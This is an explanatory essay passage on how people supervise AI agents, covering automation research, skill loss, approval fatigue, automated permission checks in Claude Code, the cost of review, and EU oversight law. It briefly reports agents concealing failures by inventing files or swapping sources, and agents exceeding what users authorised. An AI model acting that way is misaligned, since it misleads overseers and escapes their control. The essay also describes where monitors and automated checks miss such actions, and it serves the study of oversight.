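Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for the knowledge a supervisor needs at a given moment. It means perceiving what a system is doing, understanding what that means, and anticipating what comes next. The clerk might see that the agent has moved 40 passengers to the evening flight, realise that six of them will miss the last connection, and expect the airport hotels to fill up within the hour. A clerk who knows only that the passengers were moved can describe the agent's work but can't tell whether it is going wrong.

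How much awareness people lose depends partly on which stages of the work the system does. One widely used scheme divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. An agent might collect the list of cancelled flights, work out who will miss a connection, choose new flights and issue the tickets. It could also do only the first two and leave the rest to the clerk, or do everything except choose the flights.

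Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe how people who no longer control a system directly miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing and forget how to run it by hand. As a result, they perform worse when they must take over an activity they have only been watching, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In one case, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 kept compensating for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't know the engine was failing until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge had warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it.

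Experiments have reproduced the problem on a small scale. In an early one, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) handled a navigation task and then failed. How much situation awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working, and those with poorer awareness took longer to make decisions after it failed.

Kaber and Endsley varied the division of labour more finely, over ten levels that ranged from the computer doing none of the work to doing all of it. They had 30 university students eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen, with more boxes than anyone could deal with. The students missed the most boxes when they had no help. They dealt with the most when they devised the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy.

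Small experiments like these don't always agree, but across 18 that compared different degrees of automation, performance in normal running tended to improve as automation increased. The average rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1 that shows how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. Performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand tended to get worse (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29).

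The trade-off looked sharper in the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlations were 0.68 for normal running and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. The correlations also show how regularly performance got worse but not by how much, and most of the 18 experiments used students. Still, the results suggest leaving people some part in the choice if they may have to take over.

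*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports leaving people part of the decision. It compared two ways of automating a pilot's targeting task. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot decided on the release. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task, which they always did by hand.

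Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of this line of research, doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so results obtained with drifting boxes may not apply to a power station. They had failed to find the trade-off in their own study, although a defender of the earlier research blames that study's methods. The direction of the effect is plausible and fairly well supported, but these correlations are not a sound basis for predicting how a particular office will cope when its agent fails.

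The concern remains as systems improve. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what it is doing and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Operators may not notice this change. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports an experiment in which a computer secretly helped people follow a target with a cursor. The participants' feeling of control began to decline only once the computer was correcting more than 90% of their error.

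### Whether overseeing an AI agent wears down the overseer

AI agents are harder to follow than the controllers that Bainbridge wrote about. A plant's display can show the target value beside the actual one, but an agent's work often has no single correct answer to compare it with. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an overseer would have to keep up with the agent's written reasoning, choice of tools, changing plans and exchanges with other agents, all produced faster than a person can read. Much of this oversight falls on ordinary users, who are trying to get something done at the same time and may be answering so many requests for approval that they stop reading them.

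From this, Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI erodes what a person needs to oversee an agent well: attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and skill in the work itself. Companies therefore can't make an agent safe just by putting a person in charge of it, because overseeing it gradually makes the person worse at the job.

The paper reports no new data, and the studies it cites support some parts of its argument better than others. The evidence that people check AI poorly is fairly direct. Users have taken fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It includes programmers' own accounts of feeling distant from their code, and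 a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with an AI system. That study does not show that people become worse at supervising an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also infer a feedback loop. AI companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, and training counts those approvals as successes, agents could learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. Overseers would then examine the plans even less. Each step is plausible, and no developer would have to intend the result. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and present no measurements showing that tired overseers changed an agent in this way.

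The claim that oversight wears people down also covers two effects with different causes. People lose attention within a session, and a break can restore it. They lose skill over months because they have stopped doing the work, whether or not they spend that time supervising. A clerk who supervises the agent on Mondays and rebooks passengers by hand the rest of the week would be bored on Mondays but would keep the skill.

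### Skill loss among doctors and programmers

Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the examination. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

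The doctors had apparently become worse at working without AI soon after they started using it. Once the centres had introduced the AI, a trial they were taking part in randomly assigned examinations, by date, to go ahead with or without it. But the comparison with the earlier period wasn't randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit they could perhaps break more quickly than they could relearn a skill.

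*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, reports a randomised experiment in programming, although it measured learning rather than supervision. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which a programmer supervising a coding agent has to do. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance.

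The experiment took a single short session and used a chat assistant, so it can't show how a year of using an autonomous agent affects someone who already knows the work. It is better evidence for Bainbridge's worry about later generations, who may never acquire the skills today's supervisors brought to the job. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

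Some people expect the problem to pass as users get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. These arguments explain why adapting would be harder, but they don't show that users would fail to adapt. Showing that would take studies that follow the same professionals for years, with and without AI.

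### Understanding only the outcome, or relying on another AI

Another possible answer is that supervisors need to understand only outcomes. A traveller can check a flight confirmation without knowing how an airline's reservation system works. Checking the outcome is enough when the supervisor knows what a good outcome looks like, a mistake would be visible in it, and there is still time to correct it.

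Colonoscopy fails the first of these conditions. A report of "no growths found" looks the same whether there were none or the doctor missed one. Software can fail it too, since code that passes its tests may still contain an error they don't cover. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or quietly replacing a source they couldn't reach. An overseer who saw only the finished report would have no reason to doubt it. The third condition can fail in the storm example. A passenger's new ticket may be correct but leave no time to collect a child from another terminal, and the clerk may learn this only after the old seat is gone.

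A second AI could, and often should, check the first one's work. In the earlier example of a hotel in the wrong Naples, an agent made a mistake in one booking out of 200, and a traveller's quick look at the confirmation was worth $2.40. If another AI first caught 90% of the mistakes, the traveller's look would be worth only 24 cents, barely more than the 20 cents' worth of attention it takes. But the two systems may make the same mistakes, especially if they use similar models. If the checker cannot detect half of the agent's mistakes and catches 90% of the rest, it catches only 45% overall, and the traveller's look is still worth $1.32.

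An AI checker thus reduces the need for a person to check each booking, but creates a smaller need for someone to find out which mistakes it misses. Bainbridge saw the same problem with alarms. If a second alarm monitors the first, someone still has to notice when the second one fails. A company can deal with much of this problem by having a specialist occasionally test the checker on known mistakes, which takes far less work than reading every confirmation. The specialist still has to understand bookings well enough to know what to test.

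AI can also explain an agent's work to the person in charge. Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and fuller records of what agents do necessary, but they are less optimistic than those who expect these to solve the problem. They point out that people rarely study explanations in detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that a convincing one can create trust the agent hasn't earned. Explanations also don't help a reviewer who is tired after hours of reviewing. An explanation helps most when the person can check it quickly. For example, a person can confirm "I chose this flight because the other one has a 40-minute connection" in seconds, but would have no quick way to tell whether an account of how the agent weighed 300 itineraries was true.

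Following an agent's reasoning in detail also has disadvantages. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's individual decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if other methods would work better. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, adding a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. Such oversight increases the cost of involvement, *c*, and may reduce the quality of the agent's work.

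A third objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's intentions that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes, and that training on users' preferences rewards agreeable answers as well as correct ones. Perfect agents are therefore unlikely, but a company could stop supervising an agent once its remaining mistakes cost less than the supervision. An agent that orders lunch can easily meet that standard, but even a very rare mistake in a hospital's drug orders could justify keeping someone who understands the orders.

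### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

The most direct remedy is to let people keep doing some of the work. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, where that isn't practical, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and training in the kinds of mistakes agents make. These proposals follow from well-established facts about memory and attention, but neither paper measures how much any of them improves the supervision of AI agents.

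Dividing the work differently has more experimental support. Experiments on stages of automation favour having the computer search for options and carry out the choice, while the person helps decide. An agent could show the clerk three ways to get a stranded group home and issue the tickets after the clerk has chosen one. The clerk would then keep thinking about connections and hotel rooms, which clicking "approve" doesn't require. This division slows normal work, where full automation usually does better, so it makes sense mainly if the clerk may have to take over.

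Designers can also make people think before they see the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems that ask reviewers to record their own view first, so that the agent's recommendation doesn't sway them, or that ask what evidence would change their mind. They report early signs that users like systems less when they reduce overreliance. People may therefore reject designs that keep them competent, so employers have reason not to choose an agent by user ratings alone. If a question appears too often, reviewers could also start typing answers without thinking, as with Bainbridge's log.

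The two papers seem to disagree about deliberate errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving those who don't a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Both can be right if the company tells reviewers that it plants mistakes, removes any they miss before harm is done, and tells them afterwards which ones were planted. Reviewers can then judge the agent by its real mistakes. Such tests are still a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the scores for purposes other than oversight.

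Whether practice is worth paying for depends on how much work the agent does. Suppose the travel company's agent fails on one booking in 1,000, each failure costs $2,000, and two hours of manual rebooking a week would raise the share of failures the clerk can rescue from 40% to 80%. At $24 an hour, the practice costs about $2,500 a year. It saves $8,000 a year if the company has 10,000 bookings and ten failures, but only $800 if it has 1,000 bookings and one failure. The smaller company would do better to have the agent stop before it cancels a seat, and to pay an outside specialist on the rare occasions when it stops.

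## Whether human review and approval improve the result

A travel company that keeps its clerk's skills up still has to decide how much of the agent's work the clerk should check. The clerk could approve every booking before the agent makes it, check only certain kinds of booking, or step in when something seems wrong. More checking takes more time, and the clerk will sometimes block a good booking by mistake.

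### The argument for human-agent systems before autonomy

Developers should build human-agent systems before they pursue full autonomy, according to *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*. Language models can state invented facts convincingly, which is dangerous in a medical or financial task that nobody checks. People's instructions are often vague, so an agent may need to ask what they mean. If an agent causes harm, it can be hard to tell whether its developer, the company using it or someone else is responsible, and a human supervisor makes this clearer. The last reason concerns blame more than quality, since making someone answerable for an error doesn't help them notice it.

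The paper also considers the objections that people are expensive, slow and often wrong. It bases its reply on a formula in which the worth of an agent system is the value of a successful task times the success rate, minus the cost of the people involved and the cost of errors. The formula compares *g* with *c* and leaves out *v*.

The paper suggests that agents limit delay by handling routine steps alone and asking for human input only at critical points. It also argues that even imperfect feedback often contains knowledge the agent lacks. That is plausible when a person explains that a certain client hates early flights, but less so when they click "approve" on a command they barely understand.

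The paper accepts that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. Its case for putting people first therefore depends on what agents could do in 2025, and it doesn't measure how much involvement was best even then. Agents have become much more capable since, so deciding how much involvement is best now requires looking at the error rates and costs of particular tasks.

### What a review is worth

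Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds, and 5% are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly blocks 2% of the good refunds. An error that goes through costs $100, a wrong block costs $20, and each review costs $2 of the reviewer's time. Now suppose a better agent gets only 2% wrong and everything else stays the same.

| | 5% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 20 |
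| Errors caught | 30 | 12 |
| Saved by catching errors | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost of wrong blocks | $380 | $392 |
| Cost of reviewing | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net effect of review | +$620 | −$1,192 |

Review pays for itself only when the agent gets more than about 4% of its actions wrong, and the improved agent now falls below that rate. The company is still better off than before, because the improved agent without review costs $2,000 in errors, while the old agent with its reviewer cost $4,380 in errors, wrongly blocked actions and wages. The company should drop the review unless a law requires it.

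A rare but severe error can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the improved agent also makes one $50,000 mistake in every 10,000 actions, such as refunding every customer at once. That adds $5,000 to the expected loss per 1,000 actions. A reviewer who catches 60% of these mistakes saves $3,000 of that on average, so reviewing every action now gains $1,808.

The company would do better still to review only the actions that could go wrong in this way. If 50 in every 1,000 could, checking those alone costs $100 and gains about $2,940. The company lets some ordinary $100 errors through, but it no longer pays someone to read 950 refunds that can't do much harm.

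These results depend heavily on the reviewer's catch rate. With the original agent, review loses money if the reviewer catches fewer than 48% of errors. People who design approval steps seldom know the catch rate in advance, and experiments suggest it can be far below 48%.

### People and AI, separately and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

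Whether combining people with AI improved the result depended on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team used the same experimental design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

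In more than 95% of the combinations, the person had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule correct advice and accept wrong advice. If so, a reviewer who is less skilled at the task than the agent may make its work worse. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something such as a text or an image, although the gain could have been due to chance.

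Most of the AI in those studies was much simpler than a language model. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. The second comparison uses only 54 experiments because most studies never tested the AI alone.

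Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. Published experiments also tested older AI systems, so they provide little evidence of how much a person adds to the best current agents.

The design of the experiments may explain part of the disappointing result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found that most gave participants few opportunities to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. It also found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better in the studies that gave such feedback. A clerk, for example, needs to hear which bookings went wrong to learn when to overrule the agent.

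*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the benefit may be temporary. In its model, people treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on things they already know, so they count the same evidence twice. As a result, a weak AI can do more harm than good, and a very strong AI does better without the person. The two together outperform either alone only when the AI's ability is between these extremes, and that range narrows as the person's knowledge overlaps more with the AI's.

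Combining human and AI judgment can still help when the AI is stronger. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working alone answered just over a third of the questions correctly. Always picking the team's better AI for each question would have got about three quarters right. Teams of people and AI got 81.7% right. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people contributed mostly by recognising that their first guess was wrong and adopting a good AI suggestion. Having two AI answers to compare may have helped, since a disagreement meant that at least one was wrong.

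Human review could often improve the result, because people and AI make different mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. Pairing people with an AI also had more potential than pairing two AI models, because the models' errors overlapped more.

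Shi and colleagues couldn't find a rule that captured this potential. They tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found little benefit on 1,886 other questions. Combining human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. A company that wants to call in a person only when the agent is mistaken therefore needs a better signal than the agent's confidence, at least on questions as hard as these.

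### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when evidence contradicts it. It can reduce the number of errors people catch while barely changing their overall accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' study, some participants saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 62.5% for those who worked without help. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy was 20.6% with its suggestions and 36.7% without.

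The suggestions made people more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong, which is where an overseer matters most. The study didn't isolate the effect of the suggestions from other differences between the groups, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split the question into parts and pre-filled most of them, produced a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

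People can also trust AI too little, so a reviewer can block good work as well as let errors through. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had participants judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The estimates were well calibrated, so statements the AI rated 95% likely to be true were true about 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to follow it, but they often overruled it, mainly because they had too much faith in their own judgement. They also put in less effort in these cases, although this had little effect on accuracy.

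Approval fatigue instead comes from repeated requests for permission, which gradually lead people to stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic measured this with its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not that it was measuring their attention to approvals.

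Only 13.6% of the testers blocked the command. Fatigue lowered the share from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but most testers approved the command even when they were fresh. An automated check, in which a second AI model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding their review would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

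If reviewers caught 13.6% of mistakes, review in the first refund example would lose $1,700 instead of gaining $620. Reviewing every action would lose money even with the $50,000 mistakes included. Checking only the 50 risky refunds would still gain about $570, and the reviewer should also be more alert when asked 50 times instead of 1,000.

The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own code, since nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its agent could work without interruptions. The automated check performs worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised.

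People do much better when judging is their main task. Without AI help, the participants in Shi and colleagues' study recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for agents. They knew they were looking for unsafe plans, whereas the requests interrupted testers who were trying to finish a coding job. The two studies used different material, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of attention alone. But it suggests that an occasional review by someone with time to do it properly is more useful than hundreds of quick approvals.

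Poor reviewing has led people to opposite conclusions. Anthropic replaced most approvals with an automated check, while the consultant Jason Bloomberg argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) that agents should never make decisions that directly affect a business, because overloaded reviewers tend to approve whatever they are shown. Poor reviewing alone doesn't justify either conclusion. If a reviewer catches almost nothing, the choice is between letting the agent work alone and having a person do the work, and the better option depends on how often each makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

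### How current agents ask for permission

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could write rules to allow certain commands, or turn off permission requests altogether. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

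Auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files within the project because the user can review those edits later. The automated check decides whether to allow most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

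People can also take part without answering permission requests. They can ask the agent for a plan and approve or reject it before work begins, interrupt the agent at any time, or answer questions it stops to ask. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to ask for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 7% of interruptions happened because users wanted to take the next step themselves.

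### What usage data show about approvals

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier count. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were approving requests without reading them. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because an attentive reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is fine. In the refund example with 2% errors, the reviewer approves 96.8% of actions while catching 60% of the errors. The experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence, because it shows how people responded to commands they should have rejected.

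Some people also try to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.

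Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and would make sense if most steps are harmless. But people may also stop approving each step because they trust the agent more, are tired of the requests, or check the work another way, such as by running tests at the end. These explanations all look the same in a log of approvals.

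The rise in interruptions doesn't settle the question. Users who approve each step can correct the agent by refusing a request, but those who have turned off approval requests can correct it only by interrupting, so some of the added interruptions may be corrections that would otherwise have been refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, so comparing them with beginners doesn't show how any one person changed.

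Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. To find out which kind of supervision works, a developer would have to randomly assign users to different kinds, plant harmless test errors, and count how many users notice them.

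There is better reason to think that people help when they set the direction. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and it may conflict with something only the user knows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

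Users' knowledge of the subject also mattered. Sessions with apparent novices ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison accounted for the type and value of the work. A Claude model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the transcript, so users who wrote clearly may have scored higher on both. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a user helps an agent more by being able to describe a good result than by approving each command.

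### Choosing what to review

If reviewing everything is wasteful, a company needs a rule for which actions to send to a person. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* recommends that an agent ask when an action has large consequences, when the agent is unsure, or when a policy requires it. It also proposes treating repeated approvals of similar actions as a sign that the company could automate those actions. That would be risky if reviewers had stopped reading what they approved, so the company should first check a sample of the approvals carefully.

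In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those uncertain statements added almost nothing. In a radiology experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz likewise found that the best arrangement gave cases to either a doctor or AI alone, and rarely to a doctor assisted by AI.

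The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. In that estimate, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every statement. The participants were untrained, and professional fact-checkers might still have improved accuracy.

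Sorting by confidence works only if more confident answers are more often correct. They were in this experiment, but not in the two studies of harder questions. A company can test this on its own work before relying on it. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for systems in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it. Experts first judge a sample of the answers that would have gone out without review. The company then identifies the release rules whose error rate it can confidently say is below a set limit, and chooses the one that releases the most answers.

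A test of the method used questions about financial reports and an error limit of 5%. As experts judged more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Releasing answers based only on consistently high scores from the second AI either broke the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Experts still had to handle about three quarters of the questions.

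The same statistics show how much evidence a company needs before it stops reviewing. To be 95% confident that a single rule produces fewer than 5% errors, experts must find no errors in 59 released answers, or at most one in 93. To be equally confident that a disastrous refund happens less than once in 10,000 actions, they would need to see about 30,000 actions in a row without one. Few companies can run a pilot that long, which is a good reason to keep people reviewing the few actions that could do great damage, even after an agent has proved reliable enough to do the rest alone. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

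## Laws and liability rules that require a person

A company with enough evidence to stop reviewing an agent's ordinary actions may still have to keep a reviewer because the law requires one. The company then can't decide by comparing *g*, the gain in the result, with *c*, the cost of the involvement. Legislators can still use that comparison when writing the rule, provided they count harm to people outside the company. Suppose a human check costs a lender $2 per loan application and saves the lender 50 cents in bad decisions, but saves applicants $5 on average. The lender would drop the check if the law allowed it, even though lender and applicants together are $3.50 better off with it.

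Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can have the same effect even if no law mentions a reviewer. If a court would treat the lack of human review as negligence and award an extra $30,000 in one case out of 10,000, review saves the company an average of $3 per case. The company would therefore pay $2 for a review even if the reviewer never caught an error.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that books holidays wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

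Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

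An overseer needs these abilities but doesn't have to approve each output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two checkers each confirmed 20% of false matches, both would confirm the same false match only 4% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but more often if the same blurred photograph misled them both. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

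Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU's press statement *Artificial Intelligence* presents the change as a way to give businesses legal certainty and apply the rules more uniformly.

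Regulators also need the time to work out how to enforce Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has attended a course. To find out whether the overseer would press the button in time, the inspector needs a test with planted errors, like Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

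### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

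A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide safeguards.

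Reviewing decisions only when applicants ask costs much less than reviewing all of them. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 loan applications and refuses 300, 30 of them wrongly. At $20 a review, checking every refusal costs $6,000. If only 40 applicants contest, checking their refusals costs $800. Those applicants can also give the reviewer facts the agent lacked, for instance that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else with the same name. But if only 15 of the 40 were wrongly refused, the other 15 wrongly refused applicants get no help, perhaps because they didn't know they could object.

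Companies could avoid the rule if adding a token human step meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem when it first interpreted Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

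In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave applicants without an explanation, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, wouldn't owe them one for a decision it hadn't made, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The CJEU read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition, so an automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

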